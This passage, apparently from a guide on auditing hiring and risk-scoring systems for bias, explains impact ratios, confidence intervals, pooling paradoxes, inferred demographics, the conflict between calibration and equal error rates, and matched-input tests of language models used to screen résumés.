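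In June 2026 the Justice Department announced its opinion that the guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. A month later, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind them, with final action projected for November and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC also planned to propose ending employers' duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity, which could leave auditors with less to examine. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the guidelines interpret, would stay the same, and private plaintiffs could still sue over unequal effects. New York's rule has its own definition of the impact ratio and sets no pass mark, but it takes its demographic categories from a federal report that the EEOC also wants to abolish.

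### Chance and small groups

Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 applicants from group A and 90 of 200 from group B. The rates are 50% and 45%, so B's impact ratio is 0.90. The auditor can calculate a 95% confidence interval to see how much chance might have affected that figure:

$$0.90 \times e^{\pm 1.96 s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1-0.45}{90} + \frac{1-0.50}{200}} \approx 0.093$$

The interval runs from 0.75 to 1.08, which is compatible with both a tool that favours neither group and one that falls below the four-fifths line. The formula treats the applications as independent, so the auditor should first account for people who applied several times.

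The log contains every decision about those 600 people, so an auditor doesn't need to estimate what happened to them. But the auditor usually also wants to know what the tool would tend to do to the next 600, which does have to be estimated.

Another example in the city's rule shows that a ratio can mislead without a significance test. The tool advances 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. The ratio of their selection rate to that of White men, the most selected group, is 0.79, but it would have been 0.90 if one more woman had advanced. The tool also advances 95 of 226 Black men, whose ratio of 0.81 is just above the 0.8 threshold. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.37 for the women and 0.014 for the Black men. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups had the same chance of selection. The four-fifths rule therefore flags the group with the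 weaker evidence of a difference. Even the result for Black men calls for caution, because the table allows 13 comparisons with White men, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.004.

Tables that divide applicants by both sex and race contain many small groups like these, but they can show disparities that separate tables for sex and race miss. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of four groups and selects 40 White men, 60 White women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. Men, women, White applicants and Black applicants all have selection rates of 50%, but Black women and White men each have a ratio of 0.67.

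Small groups also produce more false alarms. If a tool gives everyone a 50% chance of selection, and the comparison group's rate is fixed at 50%, the impact ratio for a group of 20 will fall below 0.8 about 13% of the time. For a group of 200, the figure is about 0.2%. New York lets auditors omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they justify the omission and still publish the group's size and rate. A minimum headcount would make more sense, because a group's share of the data is a poor guide to whether its ratio is reliable. In a log of 100,000 applications, a group just under 2% has nearly 2,000 members, while a group that makes up a tenth of a 170-person log has only 17.

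### Combining jobs and employers

When numbers are too small, the EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from use of the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. New York allows auditors to pool data from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling gives the auditor more data, but it can also hide a gap. Suppose a log covers two jobs:

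| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Office | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 1.25 |

Group B has a lower selection rate in each job but a higher rate overall, because most of its members applied for the job that was easier to get. Pooling the jobs can also create a gap that exists in neither one. Suppose the tool selects 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of office applicants, regardless of group. If 300 of A's 400 applicants choose the warehouse and 300 of B's 400 choose the office, the overall rates are 50% for A and 30% for B, and the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.60.

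The auditor should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each employer and job before combining anything. The weighted average of the comparisons within each job is 0.75 for the table above. The overall figure may still matter if the employer steers people from one group towards the jobs that are hardest to get. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers of a published audit often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

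Combining results from all stages of a hiring process can also hide a gap. The EEOC guidelines start with the total selection process for a job, and if that shows no adverse impact, federal agencies usually do not examine the individual stages. An auditor of one tool has to look at that tool's decisions, because interviewers may have offset its gap later.

### Applicants whose group is unknown

Suppose the log with 400 applicants from A and 200 from B also contains 100 people whose group nobody recorded. The reported ratio of 0.90 leaves them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much including such people could change the result.

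Let $n_B$ be the number of known applicants from B, $s_B$ the number of them selected, and $x$ the number of people whose group is unknown. Assume that all $x$ belong to B. B's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of them and highest if it selected them all:

$$\frac{s_B}{n_B + x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate of B} \;\le\; \frac{s_B + x}{n_B + x}$$

Group B has 200 people with known outcomes, 90 of whom were selected, and 100 with unknown outcomes. Its selection rate is therefore between 90/300 (30%) and 190/300 (63.3%). Dividing these rates by A's rate of 50% gives ratios of 0.60 and 1.27. At the upper end, B is the most selected group, and A's impact ratio is 0.79. Since 0.60 and 0.79 are both below 0.8, the log is compatible with a breach of the four-fifths rule against either group.

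This calculation assumes that A's rate stays the same, that the recorded groups are correct, and that the auditor knows nothing about what happened to the 100 people. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. If a third of them belong to B, the same share as among the known applicants, and A's rate stays at 50%, the range narrows to between 0.77 and 1.06. But people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race, so the missing applicants may differ from the rest.

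The log often shows whether the tool selected the people whose group is missing, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing their selection rate. Suppose the tool selected 45 of the 100. If all 100 belong to B, the ratio is 0.90. If the auditor allows any division between the groups, the ratio can still range from 0.64, if the 55 rejected people all belonged to B and the 45 selected people all belonged to A, to 1.25 in the opposite case. Both extremes are very unlikely. The surest way to narrow the range is to find out more people's groups, perhaps through a follow-up survey. Any remaining range adds to the uncertainty from chance.

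### Guessing groups from names and addresses

If applicants can't or won't state their sex, race or ethnicity, an auditor can estimate it. First names roughly indicate sex. In the United States, a common way to estimate race and ethnicity is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames with the racial and ethnic make-up of a person's neighbourhood.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A. The odds that the applicant belongs to B are then 1.5 to 1. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 1,000 members of B nationally, but only one in 4,000 members of A, so a member of B is four times as likely to live there. Multiplying the odds by four gives 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86% that the applicant belongs to B. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. It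 also relies on national figures, which may not fit the people who apply for a particular job.

Mistaken group labels tend to make a real gap look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B, a true ratio of 0.70. The groups are equal in size, and the labelling method mislabels 20% of each at random. The people labelled B are then 80% B and 20% A, so their selection rate is 38%. The rate for those labelled A is 47%. The measured ratio is 0.81, so the tool appears to meet the four-fifths (0.80) threshold even though its true ratio is well below it.

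The distortion is worse for a minority. If B makes up a tenth of applicants and the error rates stay the same, about 69% of the people labelled B belong to A, and the measured ratio rises to 0.92.

Non-random errors can also exaggerate a gap. The method most easily identifies members of B who have surnames typical of the group and live in neighbourhoods where B predominates. If the tool treats those people worse than other members of B, the auditor will overestimate the harm to the group as a whole.

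Keeping the probabilities helps because it uses more of the information than assigning each person to the most likely group. An applicant with an 86% chance of belonging to B then counts as 0.86 of a person in B's totals and 0.14 in A's. This can still obscure a real gap. It is safer to ask a random sample of applicants for their group, measure how often the method is wrong for selected and rejected people in each group, and use those error rates to correct the ratio. An audit report should give the error rates and keep estimated groups separate from self-reported ones.

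### Comparing errors

Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were right. To find out, the auditor needs to know what later happened to each person. The auditor can then compare the groups on their false positive rate (the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flagged) and their false negative rate (the share of people with that outcome whom the system missed).

The best-known example is ProPublica's investigation of the COMPAS risk scores. ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk label. Critics said ProPublica's cutoff for "high risk", a score of 4 out of 10, was too low, and some preferred 7. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova,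 2017) reanalysed ProPublica's records of 6,150 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that large gaps remained at a cutoff of 7.

An auditor can rarely make this comparison from a hiring log, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. The auditor can check how many of the people hired performed badly, but not how many good applicants the tool rejected. Even a recorded outcome can be misleading. If police arrest people from one group more readily for the same conduct, new arrests will overstate that group's reoffending, and a tool that predicts arrests perfectly will appear to make no mistakes.

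### Why the measures conflict

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, responded to ProPublica by showing that people labelled high risk were about equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or White. A tool has this property, called predictive parity, when its precision, the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome, is the same for each group. ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct. Chouldechova showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool with equal precision can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

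The proof needs only a few lines of arithmetic. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. Recall, the share of those people whom the tool flags, is one minus the false negative rate. In a group of $N$ people, the tool correctly flags $Np \times \text{recall}$. For each correct flag, it makes $(1-\text{precision})/\text{precision}$ false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the $N(1-p)$ people without the outcome gives

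$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{recall}$$

Suppose precision and recall are both 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 60 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
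| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

The developer could make the false positive rates equal by wrongly flagging 140 people in the group with the lower base rate. Precision in that group would then fall to 63%, so a flag would be correct less often there than in the other group. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result about three conditions for scores that have no cutoff. Calibration within groups means that about 30% of the people in each group who receive a score of 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class is the same requirement for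 people who don't have the outcome.

Call those two averages $u$ and $v$. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate, so

$$pu + (1-p)v = p, \quad\text{which gives}\quad \frac{v}{1-u} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The balance conditions make $u$ and $v$ the same for both groups, so $p$ must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect ($u = 1$ and $v = 0$). Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The conflict applies to human decision-makers as much as to software.

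### Which measure should govern

People who favour calibration or predictive parity argue that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If a score of 7 indicated a higher risk for one racial group than for another, a judge would have a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently by race. People who favour equal error rates focus on those who are wrongly flagged. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people without the predicted outcome have done nothing to deserve higher scores than similar people in another group.

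Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, people who would not have reoffended receive an average of 2.4 extra months in a group with a 20% false positive rate, and about one extra month in a group with an 8.6% rate. This is a strong reason to prioritize reducing false positives when a label leads to punishment. Some courts instead use risk scores to decide who gets extra support. A false negative may then do more harm, because someone who needed help goes without it.

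For hiring, auditors usually begin with selection rates, because the law focuses on them and nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates a suitable goal for jobs and university admissions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. When a doctor or judge sees a score and no fixed cutoff applies, calibration is a natural place to start. It describes the score itself and doesn't depend on any later decision, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes. For a deepfake detector, error rates are the measure to use, as the sixfold gap in the FakeFinder audit showed.

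Auditors should name the main measure in the audit plan and explain which mistake it is meant to catch. Their report should also give each group's base rate, precision and both error rates wherever the records allow. Otherwise the verdict can depend on which measure they publish, as it could have for COMPAS, which looked fair by its precision but biased by its false positives.

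## Testing for bias with matched inputs

In a matched-input test, the auditor gives the system two inputs that are identical except for a demographic cue, such as a name, and compares the outputs. Records of past decisions show how each group fared but rarely why, because real applicants also differ in experience, schooling and other ways. Matching the inputs removes those differences. The test requires no past decisions, so the auditor can run it before anyone has used the system.

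A matched-input test checks only whether changing a detail such as the name changes the score, while the impact ratio compares how often each group is selected. Suppose a tool marks down anyone with a gap in employment. It will pass the matched-input test because it gives the same résumé the same score under a man's name and a woman's. But if more women than men have taken career breaks, it will still select women at a lower rate. An auditor of a working hiring tool should use both methods.

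### From employers to language models

Some early tests of hiring discrimination sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews. Two actors never match perfectly, and they know the purpose of the experiment, which can affect how they behave. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided both problems in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) by sending résumés instead of actors. They adapted the résumés of real job seekers in Boston and Chicago and usually answered each job advertisement with four, two stronger and two weaker. One of each kind, chosen at random, had an African-American-sounding name. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in all. Applicants with White-sounding names received one callback for about every 10 résumés, and applicants with African-American-sounding names received one for about every 15.

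Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent about 84,000 applications to 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, with a day or two between pairs so employers would not notice. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. Men and women did equally well on average, but as with pooled records, the average hid bias, since some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

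An employer would notice two copies of one résumé, so these researchers varied the work history and layout as well as the name, and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. An auditor can send exactly the same résumé under both names to a language model that handles each request separately, because the model has no access to the first copy when it processes the second.

### Building the pairs

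Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design of Kline and colleagues to test 14 language models. They collected about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four candidates for each. Each candidate applied twice with the same education, work history, age and gender, once under a distinctively White name and once under a distinctively Black one. This produced 24,024 pairs of applications for each model to judge.

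In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) started with 2,484 public résumés without names. They made twelve versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups. Their software compared the versions and rejected any difference other than the cues they had inserted.

A check like this matters even more when a language model writes the résumés, because it may make a candidate sound more capable when changing the name. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, recommend using a model from one family to write the résumés and a model from another to score them. Otherwise, the scoring model may give higher scores to text in its own style.

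The candidates also have to be neither too strong nor too weak. If a model accepts everyone, there is no gap to find. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave each invented candidate a minor weakness, such as slightly too little experience, so that a cue could raise a score as well as lower it. Yashwant and colleagues add some candidates who don't fit the job at all, to test whether a cue can get an unqualified person shortlisted.

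### Choosing the cues

Tests usually signal a person's group with a name, which works only if readers associate that name with the group. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each one. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive them as African-American, even though they were distinctively so in the records.

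Names can also suggest social class, so an apparent racial gap might partly reflect assumptions about an applicant's family. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who gave their children that name. Kline and colleagues used about 500 full names for each combination of race and gender, and found no significant differences between first names within a combination. An auditor who uses only two or three names per group can't make this check, and one unusual name could account for the whole result.

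Real résumés contain other clues too. Keita and colleagues combined names with titles, pronouns, memberships, languages and descriptive phrases. They might describe the female version of a candidate as an "understanding" professional and the male version as a "technical" one. This may be closer to a real application, but it makes the result harder to interpret because the clues can carry extra information. Even the title "Mrs." indicates that a woman is married.

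The auditor should check what the model infers from the cues. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to name the candidate's background, the models gave the intended answer for 98.5% to 100% of Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but for only 48% of Native American versions and 8% of White ones. In most of the remaining cases, they answered that they could not tell. An audit that compares Black and White versions might therefore be comparing résumés that signal a minority background with résumés that signal no particular background.

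Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed the names and signalled race through membership of a college alumni network. They compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory. Several models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige, so this didn't prove that race was the cause. With white-box access to some of the models, Karvonen and Marks used separate examples to identify a pattern of internal activity associated with race. Neutralising that pattern removed most of the college gap, which is good evidence that these models were responding to race.

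### Fixing the prompt and repeating the requests

Within a test, the prompt must stay the same for every candidate. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero.

A fixed prompt makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold for a different prompt. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, every prompt told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, four openly available models had racial gaps of 2 percentage points or less in the share of candidates they would interview. When they added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

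Three commercial models also showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description. The gaps vanished when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this last test, Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version because the newer one rejected nearly everyone. Removing Meta's language about diversity, which they suspected was causing the gaps, made little difference.

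These prompts were still simpler than a real hiring process, and most had no detailed job description. An auditor should therefore obtain the employer's actual prompt, including any instruction about how selective to be. The auditor should also measure the gap directly, because reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect it. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic cue, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

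The auditor also needs to know how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same, because this variation can be mistaken for bias. Keita and colleagues asked models to recommend jobs for each candidate, and in their main study the male and female versions of a résumé often received quite different lists. In a smaller test of GPT-4o-mini, they sent identical prompts twice and measured overlap on a scale where 1 means that two lists of five jobs are the same. The average overlap was 0.517 between two lists for the same version and 0.527 between lists for the male and female versions. In this test, which covered only eight résumés, changing the gender altered the lists no more than repeating the prompt did.

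Setting the temperature to zero reduces random variation in a model's answers but doesn't guarantee identical ones. If an auditor can run only a few repeats, repeating a random subset of the pairs is enough to estimate how often the model changes its answer by chance.

### Analysing the pairs

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer to both candidates in most pairs. These pairs say nothing about which name it favoured. The evidence comes from the discordant pairs, in which one candidate received a "yes" and the other a "no". There were 953 pairs in which only the White-named candidate succeeded and 443 in which only the Black-named candidate did. The gap is

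$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} \approx 0.0212$$

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

If the name made no systematic difference, each of the 1,396 discordant pairs would be like a coin toss. About 698 would favour each name, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 37. McNemar's test turns this comparison into a single statistic. With $b$ and $c$ for the two kinds of discordant pair,

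$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(510-1)^2}{1{,}396} \approx 186$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so 186 is very strong evidence of a difference. The formula subtracts 1 as a small correction because pairs are counted in whole numbers.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91% of candidates overall. If the auditor treated the White-named and Black-named candidates as two unrelated samples, the margin of error would be about ±0.5 percentage points. Comparing within pairs reduces it to about ±0.3 points.

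A statistically significant gap can still be small. The impact ratio here is about 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. But because the model accepted almost everyone, the difference is easier to see in the rejection rates, which were roughly 10% for Black names and 8% for White names. Gao and colleagues describe the gap as larger than the one among human employers, citing 1.6 percentage points from Kline and colleagues. The main figure in that experiment was 2.1 points, so the two gaps are nearly identical in points, though the employers contacted only about 24% of applicants.

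McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but these were not fully independent because four pairs shared each job advertisement. If something in an advertisement made the model respond to names, it could affect all four. In the extreme case where the four pairs always agreed, the audit would contain only about 6,000 independent observations, and the margin of error would double. To account for this, Gao and colleagues drew a random sample of advertisements 2,000 times, keeping each advertisement's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the shared advertisements hardly mattered for this model.

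Testing 14 models also calls for a correction for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0036. At that threshold, Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041) would no longer count as biased.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which can be too strict when an auditor expects several real findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/14, the second with 0.05 × 2/14, and so on. The last p-value to pass counts as a finding, along with all those before it. Grok's p-value is ninth and passes, because 0.019 is below 0.032. Gemini's is tenth and fails, because 0.041 is above 0.036. Kline and colleagues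 used a related method to identify 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, and expected about one of the 23 to be a mistake. An auditor who intends to name companies or products should choose the correction in advance.

### What 14 models did

Of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested, only the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names. The other 13 came out in 2024 or later. Nine of them significantly favoured Black names, or seven after a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, and the rest showed no clear gap. The audit also compared male and female names for most of the models. Positive figures below mean that a model favoured White or male candidates, and negative figures mean that it favoured Black or female ones.

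| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Pairs where only White / only Black name succeeded | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 / 443 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | 381 / 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 / 2,183 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | 985 / 1,234 | −2.12 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 (no clear gap) | 1,382 / 1,421 | −0.68 |
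| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (no clear gap) | 871 / 904 | +0.11 (no clear gap) |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they didn't test the cause, and the evidence for the first shift depends on a single model from 2023. The models' age can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while a larger Llama model released four months later had no clear gap.

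Discordant pairs, in which the decision changes with the name, can be common even when the racial gap is small, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Individual applicants can still lose interviews because of their names. GPT-oss-120b had no clear racial gap, yet 2,803 of its pairs were discordant, about 12% of the total. For GPT-3.5-turbo the figure was about 6%. Some of these changes may be random variation, and others may reflect particular names or jobs. Repeating the requests would help to separate the two.

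### How audits reach opposite verdicts

Keita and colleagues got a very different result on gender. They told five models to act either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with fairness training, and asked for a salary estimate for each candidate. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. The difference stayed positive when they reanalysed the data in 48 ways, for example by excluding extreme salaries. The senior role did not consistently reduce the difference.

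Both audits tested GPT-4o-mini. It was more likely to recommend an interview for a woman, but it estimated a higher salary for the male version. The results differ partly because the audits used different cues. Gao and colleagues changed only the name, whereas the male and female versions in the salary study also differed in their descriptive phrases.

To separate the two, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and tried every combination of male or female name, title and pronouns with male-coded or female-coded phrases. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter, as percentages of the average salary for the original female version:

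| Model | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded phrases | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The phrases account for the entire male advantage in GPT-4o-mini's results, so the two audits no longer clearly conflict. The result still matters to employers if men and women tend to describe themselves differently. But some of the phrases, such as "business leader", could reasonably suggest more senior experience, so a model that responds to them is not necessarily responding to gender.

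DeepSeek is harder to explain in this way. A male name, title and pronouns raised its salary estimates, but in the other audit a DeepSeek model favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points. The two audits may have used different versions of the model, and only the salary audit used pronouns. The type of output may also matter, since a model might favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less. Keita and colleagues make a similar point about Karvonen and Marks's finding that models favoured women in interview decisions, but they did not test why the results differ.

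Words that a model copies from its input can also look like stereotyping. In the salary study, the written recommendations used warmer adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men, but much of this difference came from words that the researchers had put in the résumés. When Keita and colleagues removed those words from the recommendations for both versions, most of the differences shrank sharply.

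Neither audit supports a conclusion as broad as "GPT-4o-mini favours women", so auditors should name the model version, the cue and the output in the same sentence as the finding.

### Forced choices and first positions

Some audits show a model two résumés at once and ask which is better. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) found that the rules of this comparison can determine the result. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and added short passages about community activities and interests. The passages suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or no particular background. Nine openly available models then compared pairs of résumés.

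When the models had to choose a winner, they selected minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, which an employer would normally treat as a serious warning. But when Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models chose a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared.

Forcing a model to choose between candidates can make a slight preference, or an arbitrary way of breaking ties, look like a large preference. Suppose the Anglo candidate wins 72 of 100 forced comparisons and the other candidate wins 28, a ratio of 0.39. Suppose the model is then allowed to declare ties and does so 95 times. Even if the Anglo candidate wins all five remaining comparisons, counting each tie as half a win gives 52.5 to 47.5, a ratio of 0.90.

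When forced to choose, the models also overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. If an auditor always put the Anglo candidate first, the result would look like extreme racial bias. Running every pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels this effect. The auditor should also report how often the winner changed with the order. Models show similar order effects when they answer moral dilemmas.

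Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and it is poor evidence that the models rated minority candidates lower. But some real tools have to choose between candidates. If an employer has one interview slot and the software consistently breaks ties in favour of Anglo candidates, the others lose the interview, however slight the preference. The auditor should test the tool under the employer's rules, and also run a version that allows ties to measure the strength of the preference.

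### Résumés without names

Many employers remove names from applications to prevent discrimination. Tan and colleagues tested whether this would work for language models in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. Eighteen models then judged the resulting 4,100 résumés.

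The models compared each of these résumés with a version that lacked the added section, in both orders and with ties allowed. They also scored every résumé separately. Chinese men ranked highest on average under both methods, while Indian and Malay women tended to rank near the bottom. In the direct comparisons, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by about 6.5 points on average. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the disparity, which rose slightly on average.

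Some of the cues might be relevant to the job. A robotics club suggests technical interest, and Mandarin could be useful in Singapore even when an advertisement doesn't ask for it. Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required particular languages and found similar rankings across types of occupation, which weakens this explanation without ruling it out. A résumé with an extra section may also win just because it contains more. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, a résumé with a passage that suggested no particular background won 64.8% of forced comparisons with a résumé without one, more than any of the ethnic versions did. The gaps between groups in the Singapore study are therefore better evidence of bias than any group's win rate against the shorter résumé.

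Removing languages as well as names would not solve the problem. In Singapore, one model identified ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, but Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they never tested the other cues without languages present. Chen and Xiao gave every candidate the same language, English, and the models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. The models were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues their success rate ranged from 8.6% for one model to 69% for another.

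A model may recognise a candidate's background without acting on it. When the models in the Sydney study scored one résumé at a time, the average difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate, so the shortlisting test had little chance of detecting bias. A tiny difference in scores can still matter if an employer interviews only the top scorers. In the Singapore study, all versions of a résumé should have tied for the top score, but on average a group received the top score in only about 30% of jobs.

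### A check for readers

These questions apply to any matched-input audit:

- If the model compared candidates side by side, did the auditor run every pair in both orders?
- Could the model declare a tie, and if the real tool can't, did the auditor report results both with and without ties?
- Did the auditor send some identical requests more than once, and is the gap larger than that variation could explain?
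- Did the prompt include the employer's own instructions, job description and level of selectivity?
- Did the auditor test each output that affects applicants, such as interview decisions, scores and suggested salaries?

The audit by Gao and colleagues avoids the first two problems because each model judged one candidate at a time. It handles the others less well, since it relied on a temperature of zero instead of repeated requests, set no limit on how many candidates to accept, and measured only interview decisions. Random variation is very unlikely to explain a split of 953 pairs to 443, so the finding about GPT-3.5-turbo is secure for that prompt. An employer who wants to use a newer model to pick the top 10% of applicants, or to suggest their pay, would need another test.

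## Putting moral dilemmas to a model

Unlike a matched-input test, a moral dilemma has no built-in right result, so what an auditor learns depends heavily on how they pose it. The dilemma of the patient who forbids his doctor to warn his sister about an inherited disease could be used in at least four kinds of test.

In a forced choice, the model has to pick one of two outcomes, such as telling the sister or keeping the secret. The answers are easy to count, and an auditor can vary the details of the dilemma to see which ones change the choice. But the answers reveal little about the model's reasons.

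In a test of blame, the model judges something that has already happened. For example, a doctor has told a patient's secret to the patient's sister, the patient is furious, and the model has to decide whether the doctor or the patient was in the wrong. Auditors can take such quarrels from internet forums where readers vote on who was to blame, which gives them human verdicts to compare with the model's. The results don't necessarily show what the model would advise, since it might advise a doctor to keep quiet and still not blame one who spoke up.

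Other tests link each option to a value, such as confidentiality or the prevention of harm, and count how often the model chooses each value across many cases. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) turned a list of moral words into situations with two options each, then compared the choices of four models with those of 30 Chinese university students. The counts are reliable only if the labels are accurate. Telling the sister could count as honesty, care or family loyalty, and the model may be responding to something else.

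Finally, the auditor can let the model give its advice in its own words and grade the answer. This method is closest to what the doctor would see, but it is also the hardest to score.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known forced-choice test was designed for people. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website where visitors decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each picture showed two groups, and the visitor chose which one would die. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

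Visitors answered dilemmas in sessions of 13. One dilemma was entirely random, and the other 12 covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. The site also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the groups were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

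This random variation is what makes the method useful. In any one dilemma, the younger party may also be the one crossing legally, so the choice alone doesn't show whether age mattered. Over many dilemmas, the young and the old are equally likely to be crossing legally, so that advantage cancels out. The effect of age is then

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

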